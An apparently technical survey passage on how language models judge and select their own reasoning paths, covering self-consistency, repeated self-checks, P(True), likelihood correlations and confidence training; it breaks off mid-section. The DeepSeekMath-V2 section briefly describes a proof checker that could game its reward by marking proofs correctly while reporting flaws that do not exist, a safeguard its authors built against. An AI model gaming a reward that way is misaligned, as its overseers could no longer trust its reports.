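In self-grading, the model writes out a check of a path before judging it. This takes far more tokens than the one-token verdict of P(True), so it is worth doing only if it leads to better answers than using the same tokens to sample more paths and taking a vote.

### Choosing among solutions shown together

Universal self-consistency puts all the sampled solutions into one prompt and has the model select the most consistent one. Chen, Aksitov and colleagues (2023), in *Universal Self-Consistency for Large Language Model Generation*, designed it for outputs that a program can't easily count, such as summaries and code. They prompted the models without training them to judge.

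With eight solutions per question, the method did about as well as a majority vote. Google's PaLM 2-L scored 90.2% on GSM8K and 37.4% on MATH, compared with 90.4% and 37.9% for the vote. On a benchmark of database queries, GPT-3.5-turbo scored 45.5% with the method and 45.6% by running the queries and voting on their results.

The model is prompted to pick the solution that agrees best with the others, which is easier than picking the correct one. Chen and colleagues found that its choice matched the answer chosen by vote more often than it matched the correct answer. The method therefore roughly substitutes for counting answers, and it will usually pick the most popular answer even when that answer is wrong. Shuffling the solutions hardly changed its accuracy, but showing 16 instead of eight lowered accuracy on GSM8K. Kang and colleagues saw a similar decline with Llama. The difficulty of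 counting answers across a long prompt probably contributes to this decline.

### Checking each solution many times

Zhao, Awasthi and Gollapudi (2025), in *Sample, Scrutinize and Scale*, asked the model about correctness instead. Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model from 2024, both solved the problems and checked the solutions, again with prompts alone. The procedure for one question has four steps:

1. The model writes 200 solutions.
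2. It writes 50 separate checks of each solution. In each check it rewrites the solution as a theorem with lemmas and proofs, scans the result for errors and gives a verdict of 0 or 1.
3. The program averages the 50 verdicts and picks the solution with the highest average.
4. If the leading solutions are within 0.05 of each other but have different answers, the model compares them in pairs, 100 times per pair. It finds the points where the two solutions diverge and decides which is right at each one. The program returns the solution that wins the most pairings.

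The table shows how many questions each rule got right in a single run. The AIME column covers one of the two 2024 exams, and LiveBench Reasoning consists of logic and spatial puzzles.

| Rule | AIME (15) | MATH (500) | LiveBench Math (200) | LiveBench Reasoning (140) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One solution | 1 | 426 | 104 | 63 |
| Vote over 200 | 4 | 460 | 118 | 75 |
| Vote over 1,000 | 3 | 460 | 120 | 73 |
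| Checks without pairwise comparison | 7 | 457 | 125 | 94 |
| Checks with pairwise comparison | 8 | 467 | 135 | 97 |
| At least one of 200 correct | 11 | 495 | 164 | 137 |

These are large gains over voting, especially on the puzzles, although four AIME problems in one run is a small sample. Picking a single path beat voting on all four benchmarks here, whereas picking one with the earlier scores did worse than voting.

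For example, on one AIME problem, 124 of the 200 solutions ended in the wrong answer 1 and only one reached the correct answer, 601. The correct solution passed 98% of its checks. The next-highest pass rate was 76%, for a different wrong answer, and no solution ending in 1 passed more than 36%. Weighting votes by response probability could not have overcome a count of 124 to one.

Pairwise comparison mattered most on MATH, where selecting by checks alone got three fewer questions right than voting. The three leading solutions passed nearly 90% of their checks on average, so their scores were too close to separate them well. Comparing two solutions helps because the model can look for mistakes where they disagree. Language models often overlook a mistake in a long solution but can recognise it when told where to look.

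The rewriting step also helped, but less. On 1,080 solutions to hard MATH problems, the model with the full prompt rejected 14% of correct solutions and accepted 17% of incorrect ones. Without the rewriting step, it rejected 16% of correct solutions and accepted 18% of incorrect ones.

Zhao and colleagues found that accuracy rose as the model wrote more solutions, with the number of checks per solution held fixed. Best-of-N often does worse as the sample grows. They measured accuracy only on questions that had at least one correct solution in the sample and that a vote did not already answer correctly. They suggest that a larger sample is more likely to contain a correct solution that is also clearly written, which is easier for the model to verify.

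Repeating a check reduces only random error. If the model accepts a particular wrong solution 80% of the time and a correct one 70% of the time, more checks make the wrong one more likely to rank higher.

### The price of a written check

Each check of an AIME solution took about 13,000 tokens, so checking 200 solutions 50 times each took 130 million tokens and cost about $650 per question at the prices of the time. On the other benchmarks, Zhao and colleagues first ran ten checks per solution and discarded the weakest solutions, which reduced the cost to about $200. Using the cheaper Gemini 1.5 Flash as the checker reduced it further, to $12. With Flash checking Pro's solutions, the method solved seven AIME problems, but on MATH it got 456 questions right, four fewer than Pro's plain vote.

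On AIME, a vote apparently would not have done as well as self-grading, even with as many tokens. A vote over 10,000 solutions, which could take up to 82 million tokens, was no more accurate than a vote over 50.

With smaller token budgets, drawing more samples seems to work better than self-criticism. In *Self-Refine* and *Reflexion*, a model criticises its own answer and tries again, and Reflexion also keeps a memory of past failures. *Sample More, Reflect Less* (2026) measured how many tokens each method used and compared it with repeated sampling that used the same number. Both methods did worse than repeated sampling with models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. Because they revise answers instead of ranking a fixed set, the result is only indirect evidence about selection.

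"Equal cost" also depends on which tokens are counted, because a checker reads a lot of text as well as writing some. *When Is Proof-Step Verification Worth Its Cost?* (2026) used a mixture of models to check GPQA solutions step by step. The verification was equivalent in cost to about eight further samples when counting only the tokens written, and to 19 when also counting the tokens read.

These comparisons all test written checks against more sampling. Tests against P(True) or likelihood on the same token budget are hard to find, but they would be useful because a 13,000-token check takes several hundred times as much compute as a P(True) verdict. The strength of P(True) as a baseline also varies by model. In *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?*, Phalod (2026) found that one-token verdicts beat mean log-probability on multiple-choice questions for some models and lost to it for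 others.

### Measuring how much better a model judges than it generates

Self-checking can help only if a model judges solutions better than it writes them. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, turned this idea into a measurement. Let $J(f)$ be the average accuracy of generator $f$, and let $f[w]$ be the same generator after reweighting its outputs by the verdicts of a checker $g$. Then

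$$\text{gap}(f, g) = J(f[w]) - J(f)$$

In most of the experiments, the weights are 0 or 1, so the gap is the accuracy of the paths that pass the check minus the accuracy of all the paths. For self-checking, $f$ and $g$ are the same model. If 40% of a model's paths are correct and 55% of those it approves are correct, the gap is 15 percentage points.

Song and colleagues call this the generation-verification gap, and a large gap in their sense means that checking helps a lot. The term usually refers to the difference between the ceiling and the accuracy that selection achieves, so a large gap usually means that selection is missing many correct paths.

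Song and colleagues sampled 128 responses per question and had the model judge each one once. They used base models, which aren't trained to follow instructions or hold conversations, and put four worked examples in each prompt. They didn't train any checker on labelled verdicts, but they did choose the cut-off scores that worked best. The three checks were a one-token verdict of "Correct" or "Incorrect", which is close to P(True), a written check ending in yes or no, and a written check ending in a mark from 1 to 10. The table shows the gap in percentage points for the Qwen2 models. Its last column is for keeping only responses that passed all three checks.

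| Parameters | One-token verdict | Written yes or no | Written mark, 1–10 | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 3.4 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 3.1 |
| 1.5 billion | 5.3 | 1.3 | 2.8 | 7.6 |
| 7 billion | 4.7 | 2.4 | 2.0 | 5.5 |
| 72 billion | 2.4 | 2.5 | 2.1 | 3.7 |

Writing out a check did not help the three smaller models. Their one-token verdicts gave larger gains with a fraction of the compute. One likely reason is that a one-token probability can take any value, while the written marks clustered, with 10 the most common mark for every model. The filters kept different shares of the responses, so the columns are only roughly comparable.

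However, the one-token verdict was less dependable across models than written checks. In some settings it gave no gain for Llama-3-8B or for the Qwen1.5 models with 14 and 32 billion parameters, whereas written checks always helped medium and large models on GSM8K and MATH. Combining the two usually helped because they make different mistakes.

Another method was a tournament in which the model compared responses two at a time and the winners advanced to the next round. The model had a mild bias toward the response shown first, choosing it 56% of the time on average. Each round generally improved accuracy by less than the one before, because the remaining wrong responses were ones the model had already misjudged.

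The gap shrinks as the generator gets better, because its remaining mistakes are harder to spot, and it grows as the checker gets better. When a model checks itself, making it larger changes both the generator and the checker. To separate the two effects, Song and colleagues divided the gain on each question by the room left for improvement. For written marks, this relative gap rose steadily with pre-training compute.

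### Tasks where checking adds nothing

The gap almost disappeared on trivia. Qwen2-72B answered 41.5% of a set of factual questions correctly, and filtering by its one-token verdicts changed accuracy by less than a point. The smaller Qwen2 models gained equally little. This makes sense because confirming who won a particular election takes the same knowledge as answering the question, so a model that lacks the fact can't check its answer.

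Checking a Sudoku solution should be easier than finding one, since finding it can take a long search and checking it only requires looking at each row, column and block. Song and colleagues tested models on 288 small puzzles on a four-by-four grid. Qwen2-72B solved 8.8% of them per attempt, and filtering by its own written checks raised that to 25.8%. The 7-billion-parameter version solved 2.1% and gained nothing from filtering. Only the largest models they tested could check Sudoku solutions well enough to benefit, even though a short program can check them perfectly.

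Very small or weak models also had this problem with mathematics. Llama-2-7B and the smallest Qwen1.5 model solved some of the questions, but almost no form of self-checking helped them. So self-checking helps only when checking an answer is easier than producing it and the model is capable of doing the check.

### The early case against self-correction

The best-known argument against self-evaluation came from experiments in which the model revised a single answer. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked models to answer a question, review the answer and answer again. Two rounds of review lowered accuracy on GSM8K from 95.5% to 89.0% for GPT-4, from 75.9% to 74.7% for GPT-3.5 and from 62.0% to 36.5% for Llama-2-70B. The models were prompted to review their answers but had not been trained to judge them.

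Some earlier papers had reported gains because they used the answer key to decide when to stop revising. With the key, GPT-3.5's accuracy rose to 84.3%. Accuracy can't fall in this setup because the model retries only the questions it got wrong. Without the key, GPT-3.5 changed correct answers to incorrect ones more often than the reverse.

A strong model must judge its own answers very reliably for revision to improve its accuracy. If GPT-4 starts at 95.5% and wrongly abandons one in twenty of its correct answers, it loses 4.8 points, more than the 4.5 it could gain by fixing every mistake. Choosing among samples requires less of the checker, which can be far too harsh or too lenient as long as it still scores correct paths higher than incorrect ones. The 2023 results are therefore compatible with the later success of repeated checks.

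Huang, Chen and colleagues also tested debate, where several copies of a model criticise one another's answers. With nine GPT-3.5 responses per question, debate scored 83.0% on GSM8K, compared with 88.2% for a plain vote. They concluded that debate mostly worked as an indirect way of voting.

### When models favour their own work

Self-grading is less reliable when a model overrates its own work. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* reports that language models rate their own text higher than text by other models or people.

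A model's preference for its own work over a person's doesn't necessarily harm best-of-N, where every candidate comes from the same model. If the model raises the scores of all its paths by the same amount, their order doesn't change. The preference does harm when it raises the scores of some wrong paths more than those of correct ones. According to a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum page about self-preference, this could happen because judging an answer involves answering the question again, and a model is likely to answer it the same way twice. A model that tends to add when the egg problem calls for subtraction may well add again while checking.

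Some evidence links this leniency to likelihood. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) compared many pairs of solvers and checkers and measured the mean log-probability that each checker assigned to each solver's solutions. After adjusting for differences between solvers, checkers accepted incorrect solutions more often when they assigned higher likelihood to the solver's text. A written check and a likelihood score may therefore fail on the same paths. However, the benefit of checking fell as likelihood rose only when the solver and checker came from different model families, so this does not show that self-checking is always the worst arrangement.

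Models can be just as lenient with another model's work. Zhao and colleagues collected solutions that had caused trouble in their Gemini experiments and gave them to other models with a simple prompt. GPT-4o identified only 31% of the incorrect solutions, and OpenAI's reasoning model o1-preview identified 69%. When asked to pick the correct solution from a pair, GPT-4o was right 43% of the time, which is below chance, and o1-preview was right 85% of the time. The researchers had selected hard cases, so ordinary mistakes should be easier to catch.

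### Training a model to mark proofs

Leniency is especially harmful when models grade proofs, because proofs often have no final answer to vote on. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) found that a model asked to write a proof and then assess it tended to call the proof correct even when a separate trained checker easily found flaws. They responded by training proof checking on labelled verdicts.

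Mathematicians marked a set of model-written proofs against a rubric. A complete and rigorous proof got 1, a sound proof with small errors or omissions got 0.5, and a proof with a fatal error or gap got 0. The checker learned to list the problems in a proof and then give a mark $s'$. Its training reward was highest when this matched the expert's mark $s$:

$$R_{\text{score}} = 1 - |s' - s|$$

A checker could earn this reward by giving a flawed proof the right mark while reporting flaws that don't exist. Mathematicians therefore also marked the checker's written analyses, and Shao and colleagues trained another model on those marks to judge whether the reported problems were real. Adding its judgement to the reward raised the analyses' average quality, as scored by that same model, from 0.85 to 0.96 without making the proof marks less accurate. The proof generator then learned to assess its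 own proofs by the same rubric. In the last two rounds of training, labels generated automatically from many checks replaced human labels.

For the hardest problems, the final model wrote 64 proofs and assessed each one 64 times itself, without a separate checker. It then took the 64 proofs with the best average scores, paired each with eight of its assessments, and wrote a revised proof for every pair. It repeated this for up to 16 rounds, stopping early if a proof passed all 64 assessments.

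Passing 64 checks is strong evidence against a flaw only if each check has some chance of catching it, since a flaw the model never detects will pass any number of checks. If each check independently has a 5% chance of catching the flaw, the probability that all 64 miss it is $0.95^{64}$, or about 4%.

Human experts marked the resulting proofs. The model fully solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. At the 2024 China Mathematical Olympiad, it fully solved four of six and earned partial credit on another. It scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition where the best human score was 90. The proofs of the fully solved problems had passed all 64 checks, and the model usually identified real flaws in its other proofs.

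Those scores reflect revision as well as selection. A test on 31 problems from the 2024 Olympiad shortlist comes closer to isolating selection. The model made 32 separate attempts at each problem, assessing and then revising each one. The attempts it marked highest were significantly better proofs than the average attempt. However, Shao and colleagues scored the proofs with their own trained checker, which had also supplied the reward for training the generator, so a flaw that both models miss would not have lowered the score.

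## Does a higher score go with a correct answer?

Selection tests evaluate a score together with the rule that uses it. In correlation studies, researchers record each path's score, check whether its answer is correct, and measure how closely the two are related, without changing the model's output.

### Likelihood at four levels

Zenn and Geiping ran a study of this kind for summed log-probability on 14 models from the Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and Olmo3 families, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. Half were base models and half had further training to follow instructions. The six benchmarks were MATH-500, GPQA, MMLU, MedQA (medical questions), HumanEval (programming) and IFEval (following instructions), with up to 500 prompts each.

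They also compared eight decoding methods, or ways of producing text from a model's probabilities: low-temperature sampling, three kinds of truncation, beam search, best-of-N by likelihood, and two methods that approximately sample from the power distribution. The table shows the results at each of four levels.

| Comparison | What varies | Does accuracy rise with log-probability? |
|---|---|---|
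| Across questions | The question, for one model, benchmark and method | Usually, and most strongly on MATH-500 |
| Across settings | One setting of a method, such as the temperature | About as often as it falls |
| Across methods | The decoding method | Not consistently |
| Within one question | The path, among 32 sampled at a temperature of 0.25 | On average, only on MATH-500 |

Across questions, the correlation between score and correctness depended on the benchmark and on whether the model was a base model, but hardly on the decoding method. It was mostly positive for instruction-trained models. For base models it was negative on IFEval, perhaps because the most natural continuation of a text often ignores an unusual formatting instruction. Dividing the score by answer length barely changed the rank correlations, so longer answers to harder questions don't fully explain the pattern.

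Zenn and Geiping found a nearly perfect correlation on MATH-500, but their method makes the relationship look stronger than it is. They sorted the answers into ten equal groups by log-probability and correlated the groups' averages, which hides the scatter within each group. For example, if accuracy and average log-probability both rise in even steps across the groups, with accuracy going from 45% to 55%, the correlation between the group averages is exactly 1, but the AUROC is only about 0.54. Zenn and Geiping's rank correlations on individual answers show the same pattern across benchmarks but are less extreme.

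A method's settings could almost always be adjusted to produce more likely text, but that text was often less accurate. Even with the best setting for each method, chosen using the answer key, no method reliably beat plain low-temperature sampling.

Choosing a path means comparing paths within a single question, and there positive and negative correlations between score and correctness were about equally common. MATH-500 was the only benchmark where the average correlation was positive. Votes weighted by probability often did worse than plain votes, which is to be expected if the weights carry little information. If the weights were raw sequence probabilities, as the paper's definition suggests, a few short paths would also have dominated the vote.

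Voting over paths drawn from the power distribution mostly improved accuracy on MATH-500, where likelier paths tended to be right, and mostly lowered it on GPQA and MMLU. All these results come from fairly short solutions, because the researchers capped paths at 3,072 tokens and turned off Qwen3's long reasoning mode.

### Why the link strengthens with accuracy

The correlation across questions tended to be stronger where accuracy was higher. Over all combinations of model, method and benchmark, its strength correlated with accuracy at 0.66 for base models and 0.59 for instruction-trained ones. The trend was similar but noisier for single prompts, where log-probability was a better guide to correctness if the model usually answered the prompt correctly.

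Zenn and Geiping don't test a mechanism, but some algebra suggests one for single prompts. Let $s$ be the probability that the model answers a question correctly. The probability of a correct path is $s$ multiplied by that path's share of the probability of all correct paths. Taking logarithms and averaging over paths sampled at a temperature of 1 gives

$$L_{\text{right}} - L_{\text{wrong}} = \log\frac{s}{1-s} - (H_{\text{right}} - H_{\text{wrong}})$$

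$L_{\text{right}}$ and $L_{\text{wrong}}$ are the average summed log-probabilities of correct and incorrect paths. $H_{\text{right}}$ and $H_{\text{wrong}}$ are the entropies of the two groups. Entropy is higher when a group contains many different paths of similar probability.

If the two groups are equally varied, only the first term remains, and the gap is +1.39 when the model is right 80% of the time, zero at 50% and −1.39 at 20%. Higher likelihood therefore goes with correct answers on questions the model usually gets right, and with wrong answers on questions it usually gets wrong. The correlation can average close to zero over a benchmark with both kinds of question.

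The second term can change the sign of the gap. In the three-path egg example, the model is right 60% of the time, so the first term is +0.41. The correct paths come in two equally likely wordings and the wrong path in only one, so the second term is −0.69. The gap is −0.29, so the wrong path is more likely than either correct path even though the correct answer is more common. Conversely, when wrong paths vary widely, their high entropy gives correct paths an advantage.

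Noise can easily hide this effect. If log-probabilities within each group are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10, a gap of 1.39 between the group means gives an AUROC of only 0.54.

Accuracy may also not be the cause of the trend. Results from the same benchmark clustered together, and MATH-500 had the strongest link regardless of model or method. Something else about mathematics, such as its standard notation and routine steps, could make likelihood more informative there.

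### A more favourable result for response probability

Taubenfeld and colleagues measured each score's within-question discrimination, where chance is 50%. The table shows averages over their nine models and four benchmarks, along with two measures of calibration across questions. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the confidence and the result, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one. Lower is better for both calibration measures.

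| Score | Within-question discrimination | Calibration error | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| P(True) | 62.3% | 0.030 | 0.182 |
| Response probability | 59.0% | 0.090 | 0.192 |
| 0–100 rating | 56.1% | 0.046 | 0.173 |
| Binary rating | 52.2% | 0.005 | 0.187 |

Response probability ranks paths somewhat better than chance here, which seems to contradict the correlations near zero. Part of the difference comes from the units. If a share $a$ of the paths is correct and no scores are tied, the rank correlation is approximately

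$$\rho = (2 \times \text{AUROC} - 1)\sqrt{3a(1-a)}$$

The 59.0% figure corresponds to a correlation of only 0.16 when half the paths are correct, and 0.09 when nine in ten are. A correlation computed from 32 paths varies by about 0.18 by chance, so many prompts would show a negative correlation even if response probability separated correct from incorrect paths this well on every one. Averaging over hundreds of prompts removes most of that noise, so the near-zero average on five of six benchmarks really is lower than 59.0% would imply.

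The two studies also used different likelihood scores. Response probability divides by length, whereas Zenn and Geiping used a sum. They repeated several of their comparisons with averages and found little change overall, but they did not repeat the comparison within single questions, where length can matter a great deal. In the PiCSAR tests on GPQA, the path with the highest sum was right far more often than the path with the highest mean, so the difference in formula does not by itself explain why the averaged score looks better in the comparison of these two studies.

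Temperature is another possible explanation. At a temperature of 0.25, the likelier of two tokens with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 is drawn 99.6% of the time. The paths sampled for a question are then much alike and leave out the least likely ones, which may include many garbled solutions. This narrows the range of scores, which usually weakens a correlation. Taubenfeld and colleagues do not report their sampling temperature, so this explanation remains untested. Zenn and Geiping compared answers to the same prompt from different decoding methods, which vary more in likelihood, and again found correlations centred near zero, but the comparison is weak because it includes only one answer from each method.

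Tuned weights cannot explain the 59.0% within-question discrimination, because that measure depends only on the order of the scores. Tuning does help explain why weighted voting succeeded in one study and often failed in the other. At 30 paths, weighting votes by response probability raised relative accuracy by 0.7% with a tuned temperature and by 0.3% without rescaling.

The studies also average across questions differently. Within-question discrimination gives the most weight to questions whose sampled paths are evenly split between right and wrong, whereas an average of correlations gives a question with one wrong path as much weight as a question with sixteen.

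Finally, the studies used different models and tasks. All nine of Taubenfeld and colleagues' models were instruction-trained, with up to 123 billion parameters, and two of their four benchmarks were mathematical. Zenn and Geiping also found a positive link on MATH-500, so the studies agree about mathematics. But response probability saved more samples on the varied puzzles of Big-Bench-Hard than on MATH, so the mix of subjects cannot fully explain why the results differ. Scoring the same paths by sum and by mean at several temperatures would resolve more of the disagreement.

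P(True) was more consistent, beating chance in all 36 combinations of model and benchmark. Its results ranged from 53.5% for the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 on Big-Bench-Hard to 81.4% for the 22-billion-parameter Mistral on GSM8K. Averaged over models, it reached 67.7% on GSM8K, 64.2% on MATH, 59.7% on MMLU-Pro and 57.4% on Big-Bench-Hard. Model size did not reliably predict the quality of the score, since the 22-billion-parameter Mistral beat the 123-billion-parameter one on every benchmark.

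For Gemma 2 9B on MATH, the higher-scoring of two paths was more likely to be the correct one when the gap between their P(True) scores was larger. This supports using the scores as voting weights rather than using only their order.

### Why the best-calibrated score ranked worst

The binary rating had the lowest calibration error and the worst discrimination. As in the thought experiment about easy and hard questions, a score can be well calibrated without separating correct from incorrect paths to the same question. Taubenfeld and colleagues also rescaled each score to fit the observed results before measuring calibration. If a model that was right 70% of the time rated every path 1, rescaling could change each rating to 0.70 and bring the calibration error to zero.

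The published formula for within-question discrimination gives no credit for ties, but a binary rating that often ties could hardly reach 52.2% under that formula. Tied pairs probably counted as half, as in the usual AUROC.

Which score is best calibrated also depends on the measure, because the 0–100 rating had the best Brier score. The Brier score depends on how well a rating separates right answers from wrong ones as well as how closely it matches average accuracy, so a constant rating cannot do very well on it. Neither measure predicted which score would help most in a vote, but within-question discrimination correctly ranked all four scores by how much they helped.

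### Self-evaluation across different questions

Several studies from 2026 compare P(True) with likelihood across questions, using short answers with no written reasoning. They show how much self-evaluation depends on the model and the prompt, but they do not test choosing among reasoning paths.

Phalod used multiple-choice questions from ARC-Challenge and from TruthfulQA, which targets common misconceptions. The model picked the option with the highest mean log-probability, then judged that choice true or false in a single token. The likelihood scores in the next table are the chosen option's share of a softmax over all the options, computed from either mean or summed log-probabilities. All values are AUROCs.

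| Model and benchmark | Mean log-probability | Summed log-probability | P(True) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, ARC | 0.555 | 0.753 | 0.886 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, TruthfulQA | 0.593 | 0.742 | 0.667 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, TruthfulQA | 0.611 | 0.634 | 0.548 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B, ARC | 0.511 | 0.533 | 0.463 |
| TinyLlama-1.1B, TruthfulQA | 0.562 | 0.503 | 0.363 |

Whether P(True) does better than likelihood depends on whether the likelihood score is a mean or a sum. For Qwen2.5-7B on TruthfulQA, P(True) did better than the mean but worse than the sum. The sum had a higher AUROC than the mean in eight of the ten combinations of model and benchmark, although the two scores sometimes selected different answers, so their AUROCs were not always based on the same answers.

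The wording of the prompt also affected AUROC. A second prompt, which asked the model to audit the answer, raised Qwen2.5-1.5B's AUROC on TruthfulQA from 0.548 to 0.620 but made almost no difference for Qwen2.5-7B.

DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B and TinyLlama chose the right option on ARC 28% of the time, which is close to guessing, so they had little basis for judging their answers. On TruthfulQA, a model that has learned a misconception is likely to repeat it when checking its answer. Phalod gives a similar explanation but notes that the benchmarks differ in too many ways to test it.

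Kapikiran, Decker and Runkler (2026) argue in *Also Smaller Models Can Reasonably Self-Evaluate Their Confidence* that self-evaluation does not depend on a model's general ability. They asked five models 817 questions from TruthfulQA, 1,531 from MMLU and 1,000 from MedMCQA, a set of medical entrance-exam questions. The models wrote short answers, and GPT-OSS-120B marked them against reference answers. The next table gives AUROCs for P(True) and mean log-probability.

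| Model | TruthfulQA, P(True) | TruthfulQA, mean | MMLU, P(True) | MMLU, mean | MedMCQA, P(True) | MedMCQA, mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.708 | 0.527 | 0.622 | 0.592 | 0.639 | 0.670 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.509 | 0.692 | 0.506 | 0.647 | 0.500 | 0.739 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.731 | 0.635 | 0.663 | 0.603 | 0.675 | 0.693 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 0.712 | 0.614 | 0.668 | 0.572 | 0.669 | 0.696 |
| Ministral-3-3B | 0.572 | 0.565 | 0.669 | 0.631 | 0.652 | 0.696 |

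Ministral-3-3B distinguished its correct answers from its incorrect ones about as well as GPT-4.1 did on MMLU and MedMCQA, although GPT-4.1 answered far more questions correctly. This supports the claim that small models can judge their own answers usefully. The claim that the quality of these judgments stays stable across model sizes is weaker, because it is based on the best of nine scoring methods for each model and benchmark. With P(True) alone, results ranged from chance to 0.731.

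GPT-OSS-120B's P(True) scores predicted correctness no better than chance on all three benchmarks, while its likelihood scores were informative. It is a reasoning model, and P(True) is read from one token before it has reasoned, so the score may reflect little of what it could work out. The prompt may also have made P(True) less informative for every model, because it asked whether the answer was "factual, informative, unbiased, and safe" instead of correct. Mean log-probability beat P(True) for every model on MedMCQA. The comparison isn't exact, because P(True) was computed for a single greedy answer and the likelihood score for the most likely of four samples.

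Kapikiran and colleagues also showed models four of their own answers and asked them to pick one by letter. This gave GPT-4.1 its best accuracy on TruthfulQA, 73.6%, but the log-probability of the chosen letter was barely better than chance at separating right picks from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.510. Asking about each answer separately gave slightly lower accuracy, 72.0%, but a higher AUROC of 0.648. A letter's probability depends on the other options, so two equally good answers can split the probability between them and make a correct choice look uncertain.

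### Agreement as a rival measure of confidence

Sampling many paths already provides another measure of confidence, the share of paths that reach the most frequent answer. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) compared how well this share and self-evaluation predicted whether that answer was correct, using GPT-4.1-mini on 50 GPQA questions and 50 AIME problems.

On GPQA, agreement had a rank correlation of 0.31 with correctness, compared with 0.21 for a 0–100 rating averaged over ten samples and 0.19 for P(True). These figures are very uncertain because there were so few questions. The 95% interval for P(True) runs from −0.10 to 0.45, so it could be anything from slightly misleading to fairly useful. The program could read a rating on only 39 of the questions, so the figure for ratings is hard to compare with the others.

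The AIME results were even less informative. The program found a rating for only three of the 50 problems, and those ratings were nearly constant. P(True) had a correlation of 0.12 with correctness.

Ding's main dataset is much larger, with 265,000 samples collected by 53 graduate students, and it shows that samples often agree on a wrong answer. The larger GPT-4.1 gave the same answer in at least 80% of its samples on 77% of GPQA entries, and 48% of those answers were wrong. A score would be most valuable on the questions where most samples agree on a wrong answer, but it would have to favour the few correct paths very strongly.

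Some of the agreement on GPQA also comes from the order of the options. In a separate test on 48 questions, shuffling the options lowered GPT-4.1-mini's majority-vote accuracy from 50% to 29%. The model chose the same answer text under every order on only 35% of the questions.

### Rating an answer with or without its reasoning

*Entropy Trajectory Shape Predicts LLM Reasoning Reliability* (Zhao, 2026) reports the weakest result for self-evaluation. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct answered 300 GSM8K problems once each and then judged its own answers. Its 0–100 rating had a rank correlation of 0.019 with correctness, and its probability of answering "Yes" had a correlation of −0.019. The mean log-probability of the first reasoning step did better, at 0.166, equivalent to an AUROC of about 0.60.

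The judging prompts showed the model only the question and the final answer. To give a one-token verdict without any working, the model has to solve the problem again in a single step. Taubenfeld and colleagues showed the model the whole path, and P(True) ranked GSM8K paths correctly in 62% to 66% of pairs for the three Qwen2.5 models they tested. The two studies measure different things, but the contrast suggests that a model rates its answers better when it can see its reasoning.

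The GSM8K data also has a problem, because the model was right on 63% of the 300 problems but on about 90% of the full set of 1,319. Chance cannot explain such a large difference, so the smaller run may have used a worse prompt or misread some answers. If it marked correct answers as wrong, even a good score would show little correlation with correctness.

Zhao's own measure also uses the reasoning, but without asking the model for a verdict. After each step, the program samples five completions and computes the entropy of their final answers. On the full GSM8K set, 93.2% of paths were correct when this entropy never rose between steps, compared with 81.7% of the other paths. On MATH-500, the figures were 63.7% and 30.4%. The total fall in entropy did not predict correctness in the smaller run. The extra completions use tokens that could be used to sample more full paths. When the program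 kept the same share of questions, ranking them by agreement among three full solutions gave slightly higher accuracy than ranking them by this measure.

Reasoning further before giving a rating helps if it leads the model to find mistakes. In tests by Song and colleagues, written checks were less useful than one-token verdicts for the smaller Qwen2 models but were more reliable across larger models.

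### Training a model to state its confidence

A model's stated confidence can be much less informative than its token probabilities. Cacioli (2026), in *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, asked Gemma 3 4B 1,000 trivia questions and had it state a percentage confidence after each answer. The model gave near-maximum confidence on 97.7% of the questions but answered only 57.2% correctly. Its stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.554, compared with 0.701 for a score based on the entropy of its first token. A simple classifier trained on the model's internal activations reached 0.805, so the activations contained information about correctness that was missing from the stated confidence.

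Cacioli tried to train the model to express this information. The model answered each of 2,000 other trivia questions ten times, and the number of correct answers determined a target confidence, from 5% for none to 95% for all ten. Cacioli then trained the model on its most frequent answer to each question, followed by the target confidence. Setting the targets requires an answer key, but the trained model needs only one pass to rate its confidence.

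To avoid teaching the model false answers, the preregistered first version used only questions whose most frequent answer was correct. This restriction removed almost every low-confidence example. The AUROC fell to 0.509, and accuracy dropped by 7.6 percentage points.

Cacioli then trained a second version on all 2,000 questions, which was not in the registered plan. Its AUROC rose to 0.774, above the entropy score. A control model trained on the same answers with shuffled confidence targets reached only 0.501, so the gain came from matching each target to its question. Training for confidence seems to need examples of low confidence as well as high confidence, though this conclusion rests on one small model and an exploratory run.

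Despite this improvement, accuracy on trivia fell from 57.2% to 49.7%, perhaps because the training set now included the model's own wrong answers. The ratings also became almost binary. Answers rated 95% were right 77.1% of the time, and those rated 5% were right 22.3% of the time, so both ratings were too extreme by about 17 or 18 points. The model learned to separate likely successes from likely failures much better than it learned to give accurate percentages.

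Some of the improvement carried over to MMLU, which was not in the training data. AUROC rose from 0.535 to 0.616, and accuracy from 54.2% to 77.4%. The accuracy gain is hard to interpret because training changed the answer format, and the program could parse only 470 of the 498 responses, and just 66 for the shuffled control.

This training may do little to help choose among reasoning paths. Each target reflects how often the model succeeds on a question, and is paired with only one answer to that question. The model could learn to recognise hard questions and give every answer to them the same low rating, right or wrong. Training it to choose among paths would require correct and incorrect paths for the same question, with different targets.

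## What the scores respond to

A score can be higher for correct paths without measuring the quality of their reasoning. Wrong paths may have odder wording, for example. Experiments that change one thing at a time can rule this out, which correlations cannot. Researchers have altered the text of a path, swapped the model that scores it, and edited a model's internal activations while it rates an answer.

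### Disrupting the steps

Experiments from 2026 tested mean log-probability, entropy and self-certainty in this way. The researchers sampled ten paths per question from a Qwen, a Llama and a Phi model. The questions came from MATH-500, GPQA Diamond, GSM8K and two sets of logic problems, LogiQA and AR-LSAT. They picked the best path by each score, then computed the scores again under several disruptions and picked again:

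- They hid the earlier steps, so that the scorer saw each step after the question alone, or with nothing before it.
- They shuffled the sentences of every path.
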